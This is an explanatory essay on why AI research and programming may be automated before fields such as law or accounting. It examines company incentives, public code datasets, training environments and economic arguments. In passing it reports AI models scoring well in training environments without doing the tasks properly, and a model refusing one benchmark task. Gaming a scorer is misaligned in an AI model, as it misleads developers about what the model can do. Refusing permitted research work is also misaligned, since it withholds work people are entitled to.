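# Why AI research may be automated early: company incentives, abundant code data and task difficulty

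## The question and the terms it needs

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of building better AI systems, from writing code to choosing experiments. The definition in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) ranges from a researcher asking a model for hypotheses to a company handing the whole process to teams of artificial researchers. In the autumn of 2026, the leading AI companies are between these extremes. Their models write code and run experiments, but people still decide what is worth working on.

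Programming got this far first, and parts of AI research followed. Much other office work has moved more slowly. In *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI described a "Claude Code moment", named after Anthropic's programming tool, when AI could make a reasonable attempt at almost any coding task. Epoch AI was still waiting for fast, reliable computer use, meaning AI operating ordinary programs through a screen.

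There are three possible explanations for why AI might automate programming and AI research before fields such as accounting or law. Companies may simply have focused on programming and their own research. Data for training AI to program may have been unusually abundant. Or these skills may be easier for machines than they seem to people who spent years learning them. If the companies' focus determined the order, a change of focus could bring accounting or law forward quickly. If data determined it, somebody would first have to produce equivalent data for those fields. If the difficulty of the tasks determined it, extra money and data would help less.

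Accounts of the industry tend to combine several explanations. Mark Sullivan, in Fast Company's *Why AI labs are betting big on AI coding* (June 2026), cites three: businesses pay for coding tools, labs hope coding agents will improve the labs' models, and code is convenient training material because a program either works or does not. All three could be true, and all three predict the already evident fact that models program well, so telling them apart requires evidence on which their predictions differ.

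### What AI research consists of

AI research divides roughly into programming, machine-learning engineering and research judgement. Programming is writing and repairing software for a stated purpose. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives the example of an instruction to fix an export button that has stopped working. Anyone can check the fix by clicking the button.

Machine-learning engineering is writing, running, debugging and tuning the code that trains and tests models. A typical job is to take an existing model, replace its attention mechanism (the component that relates each word to the others) with one that needs less computation, retrain the model briefly and report how it performs. This takes plenty of programming, but the code can run without an error message and still produce wrong numbers. *AI for Auto-Research*, a 2026 survey, similarly warns against treating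 good scores on standard software benchmarks as evidence of readiness for research coding, which requires implementing vaguely described algorithms and reproducing undocumented design choices.

Research judgement, which many researchers call "research taste", is the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth the time and computing power, and of interpreting the results. For example, if a team has two candidates for a large experiment but only enough chips to run one this week, it has to choose between them. If the score then doesn't improve, the team has to decide whether the idea was bad or the code had a fault.

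*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) describes how AI researchers spend their working week, based on hour-long interviews with eight researchers and engineers, three of whom worked, or had recently worked, in large industry labs. They described a loop in which a researcher forms a hypothesis, designs an experiment, runs it, analyses the result and starts again, often with a smaller loop inside when a bug or a strange result turns up. Six of the eight stressed that planning and forming hypotheses were extremely important, but these seemed to take little dedicated time, and most of the time went to engineering and debugging. One participant guessed that debugging, broadly understood, made up about 70% of coding time, and another had spent at least a month implementing variants of a single component.

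All eight participants expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging, but they disagreed on how far it would go. Two expected agents that would carry out whole experiments from a plain-language description, two expected little beyond better assistants, and the other four fell in between. Eight interviews cannot settle a forecast, and these took place before the present generation of coding agents existed. The participants' point about hours and importance is still useful, though. A system could take over most of a researcher's working hours without taking over the decisions that steer the project, so the claim that AI research was automated early may be true of the hours and much less true of the decisions.

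Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho give a finer list of more than sixty tasks, in six groups, in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which is named after a US database of occupations. They rate each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement), and call these ratings "quite subjective". In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI sorted the output of its own coding agents by this list and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of that output.

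### How a model learns a skill

Training has two main stages, which need different data. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next fragment of a passage, using a very large collection of existing text and code. The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the correct fragment slightly more probable. Over a very large number of predictions, the model learns things that help it predict, including grammar, facts and, from the code, a good deal about how people write programs.

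In a later stage, reinforcement learning with automatic checks, the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training changes the weights to make successful approaches more likely. For programming tasks, the scorer is usually a set of tests. If the task is to write a function that adds one to every number in a list, the test runs the function on 1, 2, 3 and checks that it returns 2, 3, 4. Any function that returns the right list passes, however it is written. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used problems like this one, with an average of 7.7 tests each, to measure models rather than train them. It used tests instead of comparing programs with a reference answer because so many different programs can do the same job. Ordinary prose has no such test, so it is usually graded by people or by rough rules of thumb.

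A training environment combines a task, a workspace and an automatic scorer so that a model can practise the task. The scorer can be a test suite or, as Epoch AI explains in its overview of these environments, a second language model that grades attempts against a written rubric. Either way, the builders have to keep revising the environment because models find ways to score well without doing the task properly. Willison (2025), a programmer who reviews the field every year, dates the rise of large-scale training of this kind to OpenAI's o1 model of September 2024. He cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who gives mathematics and code puzzles as the standard examples of such environments.

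### The candidate causes

Focused effort is the money, staff and computing power that a developer deliberately devotes to one skill. One motive for it is market pull, the effect of expected revenue on which skills developers choose to train. Outsiders usually gauge that revenue by run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so a company with sales of $1 billion last month has a run-rate of $12 billion. Another motive is an internal feedback loop, in which a developer uses its current models to build the next ones. A model that programs well is then worth having even if nobody outside the company ever pays for it.

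Supply is the existing data and checkable tasks that can be used to train a skill. For programming, the obvious example is GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their projects. Chen and colleagues report that OpenAI gathered training data in May 2020 from 54 million public GitHub repositories, which contained 179 gigabytes of unique Python files. Programmers had put that code there for their own purposes, mostly before anyone thought of training a language model on it. Many tests for checking code also existed already, since teams commonly require new code to pass tests before they accept it.

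The supply of data is therefore separate from both the companies' choices and the nature of the task. If programmers had customarily kept all their code private, sorting a list would take just as much reasoning as it does now, and businesses would be just as willing to pay for a machine that could do it, but a model would have far less to learn from. In AI research, one of Owen's participants spent much of their time on problems in large computing clusters, and pointed out that research papers hardly ever describe such work. A skill like that could be in demand and require no deep reasoning, yet leave a model little data to learn from.

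Supply includes only material that would exist anyway. If a company pays engineers to write ten thousand new training environments, that is focused effort.

Intrinsic difficulty is how hard a skill would be to train with equal effort and equal supply. Nobody can measure it directly, because no two skills have ever had both, and the time people need to learn a skill is a doubtful guide to how hard it is for a machine. The obstacles that Owen's participants named are a reasonable first list of what might make a task hard in itself: reliability, open-ended planning, reasoning over long material, deep reasoning and novelty. But a task counts as novel when it is far from a model's training data, so its apparent difficulty may be a shortage of supply. Difficulty and supply are also hard to separate when checking work. Existing tests are supply, but how easily anyone could make new ones depends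 partly on the task. A program can test in a second whether a list is in order, but no amount of spending would produce an equally quick test of whether a company chose the right strategy.

Transfer is improvement in one skill that results from training on another. It may explain why scores on tests of quite different skills tend to rise together. Epoch AI suggests two possible explanations for this pattern. Companies may work on each field separately and make sure that every new model improves in all of them, or the skills may depend on some general capability. If the second explanation is right, a company that spends heavily on coding could also get better research skills or legal drafting without aiming for them.

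### From GPT-3 to late 2026

OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to predict text, including text from the web, and found that it could also write simple programs in Python. In *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha 2023), Dario Amodei, who had been at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, told the investor Anjney Midha that the Python was what really surprised him, because "we hadn't actually done any work" to get it. He estimated that Python made up between 0.1% and 1% of the data. He granted that the model could have memorised much of what it wrote, but said it could also apply the material to new situations. Amodei was recalling this three years later, and his company went on to sell coding tools, but Chen and colleagues (2021) support the core of his account. They wrote that GPT-3 "was not explicitly trained for code generation" and could nevertheless produce simple programs from short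 descriptions. The ability was slight, since GPT-3 solved none of their 164 test problems. Amodei concluded that if so little data and deliberate effort gave this result, more of both would give much more.

In 2021 GitHub launched Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. It was built on OpenAI's Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 trained further on public code. According to GitHub (2023), OpenAI first delivered a model for Python alone, and a later one for many languages did surprisingly well. Chatbots came next, and programmers copied short snippets from them by hand. Coding agents, which edit files and run the code themselves, became products in 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February and OpenAI launched an agent, also called Codex, in May. Progress is often measured by a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate,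 usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. On software tasks, Anthropic puts the time horizon at about four minutes for its best model of March 2024 and about twelve hours for a model two years later. By then its models were writing most of the code that the company added to its own systems. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities there, and in the preceding months they had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Forecasters use the term "automated coder" for a more demanding milestone, an AI that can do all the programming work of an AI company.

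AI's research judgement has improved too, though less evenly. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a team that built an open model for mathematics and search rated how independently AI handled each part of the team's work. On a five-level scale, the team gave level 4 to running experiments and to deployment, and level 2, at which AI follows procedures that people have specified, to designing model architectures and learning algorithms. These ratings are the team's impressions of its own project. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) ran a controlled test in which the model under study only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every run, did all the programming. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempt (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This result covers seven of the benchmark's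 eight tasks, because the model refused to do the other one. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and easily verified results. They also set the research problem in advance, so the test did not cover choosing the problem, which Owen's interviewees thought mattered so much.

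## Arguments that developers would automate their own research first, and the objections

People who expect AI companies to automate their own research before other work usually give one of three reasons. Research speeds up everything a company does later, so improving it early brings the longest benefit. The people who build AI are programmers and researchers, so they know best how to automate those jobs. And customers will pay a great deal for a machine that can program. All three reasons favour automating programming, but the third gives less support for automating AI research, which few customers want to buy. The reasons also differ in which skills they suggest companies would automate next.

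### Compounding

An AI company improves its models through research, so speeding up research brings forward every later improvement, while speeding up contract drafting only gets contracts done sooner. This justifies automating research first if the gain lasts and if faster research improves the skills the company eventually wants to sell.

Suppose a lab that normally makes one unit of progress a year gives up a whole year's progress to build research tools, which then raise its rate to 1 + g units a year. After n years with the tools, it has made n(1 + g) units, while a rival that never paused has made n + 1. The lab catches up when ng = 1, which takes 1/g years. That is four years if g = 0.25, and one year if g = 1, when the tools double the speed of research. A lab that would lose its funding if it were still behind two years after the pause needs a g of at least 0.5.

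The lab catches up sooner if it gives up less progress. If it sacrifices a quarter of a year's progress, a g of 0.25 makes up the loss in one year. The tools may also keep improving. If they raise the speed of research by a further 25% every year, the lab makes 1.25, 1.56 and 1.95 units of progress in the three years after its pause, and it catches up early in the third.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) writes that the size of such a gain depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks hold up the work. Suppose that researchers do the steps of a project one after another. If AI triples the speed of 30% of the work, the project takes 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 of the old time, so the lab completes 25% more projects a year and g is 0.25. If AI triples the speed of 75% of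 the work, the project takes half the time and g is 1. If AI did the 30% in the first example instantly, g would still reach only 0.43. So a lab following this argument should want AI to take over a large share of the work. Engineering and debugging are the obvious place to start, because they filled most of the week for the researchers Owen interviewed.

Some people hope for much more than a good return on tools. They expect each gain to help produce the next, until AI progress speeds up without any more researchers or chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition for this self-sustaining acceleration. Better algorithms change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they also make models more capable, so the models can help find it. Progress accelerates by itself if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the yearly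 amount of new improvement by more than 1%, counting both effects. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the first effect alone gives well under 1%. If it gave 0.4% in AI, more capable models would have to contribute over 0.6%.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate whether AI meets the condition. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, and calculate that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the figure has been rising. Even if it never reaches 15%, a company can still have good reason to automate its own research, since the lab in the example recovers its year at a constant g of 0.25, without any acceleration.

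### Proximity

Amodei gave the best-known version of the proximity argument in a 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He expected programming to be among the fastest areas to change because it is "very close to the actual building of the AI". Programming is the daily work of a large fraction of the staff at Anthropic and its competitors. He said AI will take longer to disrupt skills that are farther from the people who build it, such as agriculture.

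Amodei did not explain why closeness should matter so much. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a partial explanation. It argues that work you know well is easier to automate, and that AI companies can train on private records of their own work, such as the history of their code. They also have some freedom to decide which jobs to automate first, so their expectation that AI research will come early may be self-fulfilling. A programmer at an AI company can see at once that a model's fix is bad and may sit next to a colleague who can do something about it, while a farmer's complaint would take much longer to reach such a person.

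Amodei's second reason in the interview was that a model can write code, run it, look at the result and try again, which it can't do with hardware or biology. This reason concerns the task itself, so it would apply even if AI companies employed no programmers. He reported that models had gone from 3% to 50% on a set of real-world programming tasks between January and October 2024, and guessed that they would reach at least 90% in another ten months or so. Either reason would explain progress that fast.

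AI developers also know skills that are not easy to practise on a computer. AI companies constantly raise money, recruit and negotiate, and their staff can tell good fundraising from bad. But *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) notes that there is no equivalent of GitHub for closing a funding round. Knowing a skill well helps a company notice what its model gets wrong, but does not by itself provide material the model could learn from.

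### Market size

The idea that innovation follows demand comes from economics. In *Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu (2002) asked why new technology sometimes helps one kind of worker more than another, and described two forces. The market size effect draws inventors towards abundant factors of production, because more people can use the invention. The price effect draws them towards scarce factors, because what those factors produce is expensive. The strength of the two effects depends on how easily one factor can replace another.

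The theory clearly favours automating programming but is ambiguous about AI research. Programmers are numerous and expensive, so both effects favour tools for them. AI researchers are very expensive, but there are few of them, so the price effect favours automating their work and the market size effect does not. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* argues that if the first artificial workers need a lot of computing power, there won't be many of them, and companies will use them first where human salaries are highest, which includes AI research.

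The best evidence that market size affects innovation comes from medicine, where ageing populations change the demand for drugs independently of research. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used US demographic trends to estimate the effect and found that a 1% larger potential market for a category of drugs led to 4 to 6% more new drugs in it. That count includes generics, but in a draft of the study they estimated an increase of about 5% for non-generic drugs alone. Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues later found a much weaker response in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, estimating that a 10% larger market brings only about 2.5% more new drugs. According to the journal version of their paper, earlier studies usually found about 5% for the same 10% change.

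If these estimates held for large differences between markets, a market 50% bigger would bring about 11% more products on the estimate of Dubois and colleagues, and about five times as many on the lowest figure from Acemoglu and Linn. Both studies support the argument that bigger markets attract more new products, but neither shows whether a moderately bigger market could put one AI skill years ahead of another. Both also count new drugs, and no one has shown that AI companies respond to expected sales as drug companies do. Business spending on coding tools is better evidence on that point.

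### The claim that every serious company has one priority

Daniel Paleka makes an extreme version of the compounding argument in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025). In his view, everyone who is serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate one job, AI research, and to a first approximation "there is no point yet in automating anything else". He allows exceptions for work that earns money or attracts investment or talented people.

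The claim allows large exceptions. A company that trains a model on legal work so it can sell the model to law firms is earning money, so it fits the claim just as well as a company that ignores law. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes agents that build the next versions of themselves as an explicit milestone for every frontier lab, but a lab can announce that milestone while most of its staff work on something else.

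Paleka's argument is more useful for predicting the pace of automation. If the whole industry is always trying to automate AI research, a delay there must come from a real obstacle, because somebody would already have taken any easy gain, whereas a delay in a neglected field may only mean that nobody has tried. He therefore expects AI research to be automated fairly steadily and other intellectual work more abruptly, because companies will turn to it later with much better tools. Teachers and fiction writers would notice little change at first and then a lot. Before that, he expects a year or two in which public models perform far below their potential on tasks unrelated to AI research, because the most talented staff are working on something else.

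He also says that companies did not target particular skills from about 2019 to 2023, when models improved at many things at once because they learned from broad internet text. GPT-3's unplanned ability to write simple Python fits this account. In his account, companies then went back to choosing which skills to improve, using carefully sourced data and training environments. Focused effort cannot explain the first signs of programming skill, but it could still explain most of the lead that programming has gained since.

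Paleka also thinks people's sense of AI progress depends on how closely their working day resembles an AI researcher's. Programmers write a lot of the commentary on AI, so some of the apparent gap in AI progress between programming and other work may come from their perspective.

### The objection that most value lies in ordinary work

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett use market size to argue against automating research first. By official US estimates, privately funded research added about 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth from 1988 to 2022. Erdil and Barnett double this to include public research, which gives 0.4 points, or roughly 20% of the 1.9% annual growth in output per hour of work. They also calculate that the US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on R&D labour. A company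 that does research captures only part of the benefit, since others copy or build on its results. They conclude that AI companies would profit more from agents that can browse the web, operate commercial software and do standard office work.

They also argue from the difficulty of research, using the tasks that a US government survey lists for medical scientists. They judged that reasoning alone would be enough for only 6 of the 14 tasks, and for only one of the five most important, because the rest required things like handling toxic materials or using laboratory equipment. They argue that by the time AI could do all of that, it could also do most ordinary jobs, so they expect it to automate a large share of the general workforce before it takes over research completely.

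The argument from value is weaker against AI research than against research in general. A company might agree that ordinary work is worth 20 times as much and still automate its own research first, if that would let it automate the ordinary work sooner. Whether it would depends on g, which Erdil and Barnett argue will be small because AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. They calculate that if ideas could replace experiments only as easily as economists have found machines can replace workers in US manufacturing, an acceleration driven by software alone would run out before it had made AI ten times as efficient. They say they know of no good estimate of how easily ideas can replace experiments in AI research.

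Medical science is also a poor guide to AI research, which involves no toxic materials. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* lists several other reasons why AI research could be comparatively easy to automate. Regulation is light. Trial and error is acceptable, unlike in surgery, so a model that has one excellent idea among many bad ones is useful. But some of the obstacles that Erdil and Barnett name for research jobs also apply to AI research, including months-long projects and the need to coordinate with other people.

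The order of events so far partly fits their account. They count IT professionals among the common occupations that, in their view, others wrongly expect AI to reach only after research. Businesses also hire programmers for a great deal of work that isn't research, so they would expect AI to automate programming before research judgement. It is harder for them to explain why programming is so far ahead of other office work, on which employers also spend enormous sums. Their main prediction was about the complete automation of research, and it is not yet clear whether it was right. Erdil went on to co-found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, according to the description of the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. Like Amodei, he has a business that would benefit if he were right.

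### The objection that research skill may not spread

Compounding is worth much less if faster research improves only a few skills, which Tom Reed thinks is likely. He accepts that AI companies may soon automate their own research, but disputes that this would quickly produce models that are good at everything else.

Reed argues that models become good at what they can practise, and that companies now create this practice piece by piece. He cites Mechanize's account of its own product, in which one engineer works for a week on a training environment that corrects a single failure in a leading model. For most jobs, he says, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work, which he compares to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of from games. Programming is the main exception, because code is both the work and a record of it. Reed guesses that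 if the internet had never existed, people would have needed tens of billions of hours to make up for the missing programming material, and he thinks most other occupations are in that position now.

Reed also does not expect automated researchers to invent the missing practice, since they could not tell whether it was any good. He points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a widely used test made from real software problems. If a company relied on such scores, they could rise without the model becoming more useful. The "Goodhart" in his title refers to the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. He thinks only real customers can correct this problem, and AI companies are their own customers for code and for some marketing, communications and legal work.

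If Reed is right, a lab would take longer to break even. Suppose its research tools have a g of 0.25 but improve only the skills that account for 40% of what it wants to sell. The effective gain is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, so the lab needs ten years instead of four to recover its lost year. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this possibility by separating narrow capabilities, such as those measured by AI research benchmarks, from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy.

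A reader replied to Reed's essay that companies would deploy models first in industries where that is easy, collect data there, and then see more general ability emerge, perhaps suddenly. In another discussion, a commenter on Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, argued similarly that many present abilities already come from fairly distant generalisation and that there is no reason for this to stop. Reed allows that he may be underrating reinforcement learning, but he thinks companies with good evidence of broad generalisation would have shown it by now. This argument is weak because companies keep many results private. Experiments can measure generalisation directly by training a model on code and testing it on something else.

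Reed attributes programming's early lead to existing records that models learned from, an explanation that doesn't require any special decision by the companies. He also describes the industry as having converged on coding and AI research, but his essay doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

### What to build once building is easy

Eric Drexler's *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation*, published in AI Prospects, assumes that AI will automate much of AI research and asks what developers should then build first. Scarce staff, development cycles of several months and frequent failures now limit what a lab can attempt. Automation eases all these limits, so a team that used to spend months on one variant of a system could test hundreds at once. Because projects would then differ less in difficulty but still differ in value, he argues that developers should choose by value. He would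 put scientific tools, medical advances and ways of finding agreements that benefit all sides ahead of systems that could weaken biosecurity or strategic stability.

This is more advice than prediction, but it shows a limit of the compounding argument, which gives developers a reason to automate research first but does little to predict what they would automate second. If Drexler is right, the order after that will depend more on people's choices than on how hard each task is.

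Automation does not reduce every kind of difficulty, though. A lab that can build a hundred versions of a legal model in a day still has to find out which gives the best advice, and that may take real cases and experienced lawyers. Drexler observes that research careers reward visible progress on established metrics, so developers may well keep choosing skills that are easy to measure even when they don't have to.

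He compares capabilities to gates that open only when pushed, so the only way to find out whether one is ready to open is to push it. If he is right, slow progress in a field that few developers have seriously attempted is weak evidence of how hard that field is.

### Why the order alone cannot settle the cause

A small model makes the difficulty precise. Suppose that the number of years until AI masters a skill is its intrinsic difficulty divided by the product of focused effort and supply:

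years = difficulty / (effort × supply)

The units are arbitrary and the numbers below are invented. In all three cases, AI masters coding after 2 years and law after 12, and the industry has 7 units of effort to divide between the two fields.

| Case | Skill | Difficulty | Effort | Supply | Years | Years if efforts are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: focus | Coding | 24 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
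| A: focus | Law | 12 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| B: difficulty | Coding | 7 | 3.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B: difficulty | Law | 42 | 3.5 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| C: data | Coding | 42 | 3.5 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| C: data | Law | 42 | 3.5 | 1 | 12 | 12 |

In case A, coding is twice as hard as law but has twice the supply, so these differences cancel. With equal effort, AI would master both skills after about 3.4 years. Coding comes first only because developers put six times as much effort into it, and law would come first if they swapped the efforts. In case B, developers treat the two skills alike, but law is six times as hard. Swapping the efforts would change nothing because they are equal. In case C, the skills are equally hard and get equal effort, but coding has six times the supply.

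Nobody could tell these cases apart from the dates alone. In each case, law takes six times as long as coding, and that factor of six is the product of three ratios: how much harder law is, how much more effort coding gets, and how much more supply coding has. The product is 0.5 × 6 × 2 in case A, 6 × 1 × 1 in case B, and 1 × 1 × 6 in case C. Infinitely many other combinations also give six.

Case A gives a different result from cases B and C if developers move all their effort to law as soon as AI has mastered coding. In case A, AI has by then covered 2 of law's 12 units of difficulty, and 7 units of effort a year finish the remaining 10 in about 1.4 years. This is the abrupt change that Paleka expects outside AI research. In cases B and C, AI has covered 7 of law's 42 units, and the remaining 35 take another five years. Telling case B from case C would require measuring the supply of legal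 and programming material directly.

Transfer between skills would narrow the gap between them. If half of the effort on coding in case A also improved law, law would get 1 + 3 = 4 units of effort and arrive after 3 years instead of 12. A long gap would then be hard to explain by focus alone, because work on the favoured skill would keep improving the neglected one. The argument about focus therefore depends heavily on whether Reed is right that skills transfer poorly.

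The model also treats effort, supply and difficulty as separate, but in practice they influence one another. Companies tend to spend more where plentiful data and quick checks already make progress visible. A company may move to a new skill because that skill has just started to improve, and the progress that follows would then make the decision seem to have had more effect than it did. The most informative cases are those in which a company changed its focus for an unrelated reason, such as a change of management or the loss of a large customer.

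## How much code, checkable work and AI research text there is, and what it leaves out

The supply of code is easier to measure than effort or difficulty, because several groups have collected public code for training models and published the totals in tokens. A token is a short fragment of text that a model reads and predicts, about 0.8 of an English word.

### The size of the public record

The best documented collection is The Stack, which Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, started in 2022 with the software firm ServiceNow. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, explain how they built the second version. They took the latest state of GitHub projects from the archive of Software Heritage, a non-profit organisation that preserves source code. They removed near-duplicates, machine-generated files and code whose owners objected, and then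 added other technical and scientific text. The largest of their StarCoder2 models learned from 913 billion different tokens:

| Material | Billions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Source code in 619 programming languages | 775 |
| Notebooks, which mix code with notes and sometimes results | 33 |
| Scientific papers from the website arXiv, in all fields | 30 |
| Pull requests (proposed changes and their reviews) | 20 |
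| Mathematical web pages | 14 |
| Issues (bug reports and requests) | 11 |
| Questions and answers from Stack Overflow, a programmers' forum | 10 |
| English Wikipedia | 6 |
| Software documentation | 2 |
| Other | 12 |

According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a third version has about 4.9 trillion tokens from 173 million repositories, as they stood in August 2025. That is six to nine times as much code as in version 2, depending on whose count of version 2 one uses. Part of the growth comes from better collection rather than two years of new code, since the team crawled GitHub directly this time and found that a bug had made version 2 discard more files than intended.

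Software Heritage, the archive behind version 2, has also kept growing. It reported 27 billion different source files from 421 million projects in its review of 2025 (Software Heritage, 2026), and it had 28 billion by late March.

How much code a developer can use depends on how cautious it is about copyright. *Common Corpus* (2025) drew on the first two versions of The Stack but kept only permissively licensed code, which came to 283 billion tokens after quality filtering. Lozhkov and colleagues also kept files with no licence. Even so, *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) calls code one of the most openly licensed forms of text, and credits the free software movement, whose members publish their programs for others to use and change.

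The 4.9 trillion tokens of code in the new Stack are a small amount compared with all public text. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, later updated), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimate that the web pages indexed by search engines held about 510 trillion tokens in 2024, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They think 10 to 40% of web text is good enough for training once duplicates are removed. On the central estimate, that leaves roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens, and the code in the Stack equals 2 to 10% of that. But 4.9 trillion tokens is a lot for one occupation. It is about a third of the 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train its Llama 3 models, one of the largest training sets that Villalobos and colleagues list.

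AI wrote some of the newest code. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that a 2025 crawl of GitHub includes a substantial amount of code that models wrote or helped to write, and *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) searches more than 180 million repositories for traces of coding agents. Programmers are also publishing less of their own problem-solving on Stack Overflow, where activity has fallen since the release of ChatGPT. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) examines this fall using 60 million questions and answers. Most of the human-written material therefore dates from before coding models, and other occupations could not build up an equivalent today without including a good deal of AI writing.

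### What a repository records

A repository holds a project's files and the history of their changes. Each time programmers save a set of changes, called a commit, the system records the old and new lines, the date, the author and usually a short explanation. On GitHub, people report faults and ask for features in issues. In a pull request, a programmer proposes a change, and others comment on it before somebody accepts or rejects it. Many projects also include automatic tests.

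In an invented example, a company uses a free date library to send monthly invoices. One customer signs up on 31 January 2025, and when the company's program requests the same day a month later, the library returns 3 March. The company opens an issue reporting this and says it expected 28 February. A project maintainer finds that the library adds one to the month, gets 31 February, and carries the three extra days over into March.

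A volunteer writes a test that adds a month to 31 January 2025 and expects 28 February. The test fails, which confirms the fault. She changes the code to return the last day of the month whenever the new month is too short, the test passes, and she opens a pull request that links to the issue. GitHub then runs the project's other tests, and an old one that adds a month to 15 December fails because her code tries to look up the length of month 13. She corrects this in a second commit. A reviewer asks about leap years, so she adds a test that adds a month to 31 January 2024 and expects 29 February. All the tests pass, the project accepts the change, and GitHub closes the issue.

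Nobody in this story meant to produce training data, but the record now contains a complaint in ordinary language, the faulty code, a flawed repair, its correction, and tests that the old code fails and the new code passes. A developer can later give a model the complaint and the faulty code, hold back the tests, and use them to score the model's repair. Many training environments are based on this method.

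Training collections keep only part of this record. Lozhkov and colleagues started with about 300 million pull requests and trained on 3.3 million. Among other filters, they removed pull requests that nobody had approved or merged and kept fewer from projects that had a great many. Pull requests and issues together make up about 3% of their tokens. They took only the latest version of each project's code, and Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* does the same. Its documentation lists how many commits, issues and pull requests each repository has, but the collection does not include their text. The Software Heritage archive also stores earlier versions of each project, in a network of about 50 billion linked items, according to a talk by Zacchiroli (2026).

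Developers who want more records of work in progress can collect or imitate them. The training mix in *OctoLong* (2026) includes 2.3 million samples of issue reports and pull-request discussions from GitHub. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes having 10.6 trillion tokens of web text, code and mathematics, and supplementing real code with derived and synthetic material such as tests, commit messages and code reviews. Synthetic material comes from focused effort rather than the existing supply of data, but it is easy to produce because so much real code is available to base it on.

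### AI research text

There is far less public text about AI research. The arXiv papers in the table amount to 30 billion tokens, about 4% as much as the code. They come from every field that uses the site, including physics and mathematics, so only some are about machine learning. The snapshot dates from 2023 or earlier, and researchers have posted many more papers since. Even so, 30 billion tokens is not a trivial amount, since GPT-3 learned to write simple Python from data that Amodei estimated was 1% or less of its training set.

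Much of the work behind research papers is code, which authors usually put on GitHub if they release it. Lozhkov and colleagues do not count this code separately in their 775 billion tokens, so the share that came from AI research could be small or quite large.

The nearest thing to a public record of people doing machine-learning work is Kaggle, a website that runs competitions to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. It has released 3.6 million notebooks, which are documents that combine code with the author's notes. Lozhkov and colleagues removed the very short and broken ones, found that 78% of the rest were near-duplicates, and kept 580,000, or about 1.7 billion tokens. These notebooks came without the code's output, so a model trained on them could learn how a contestant built something but not how well it worked.

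Other notebooks include results, and Lozhkov and colleagues kept those results in one of their datasets. The makers of version 3 removed results from the training edition. Their crawl had also skipped binary files and anything larger than 5 megabytes, which would exclude most trained models and large tables of experimental data. These choices are sensible for teaching a model to program, but a model can learn little about research from an experiment without its result.

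Even less is public about how very large models are trained. Lozhkov and colleagues name three projects, OLMo, Pythia and BLOOM, that released their training data and software along with the finished models. They contrast these with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, whose makers did not disclose how they developed them. One of Owen's interviewees said papers hardly ever describe debugging on large computing clusters. That work happens mostly inside companies like OpenAI and Google.

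### Law and accounting

Lawyers and accountants publish a lot too, but mainly finished work. Court judgments and statutes are public in many countries, and listed companies publish annual accounts and sometimes important contracts. A judgment sets out the arguments and the decision, but not the memo advising the client to settle, the earlier drafts of the contract, or the email in which a partner explained why one draft was dangerous. Published accounts give totals without the thousands of entries behind them or the auditor's questions about a doubtful invoice. Confidentiality keeps most of this private, so law and accounting have no public equivalent of the date library's pull request.

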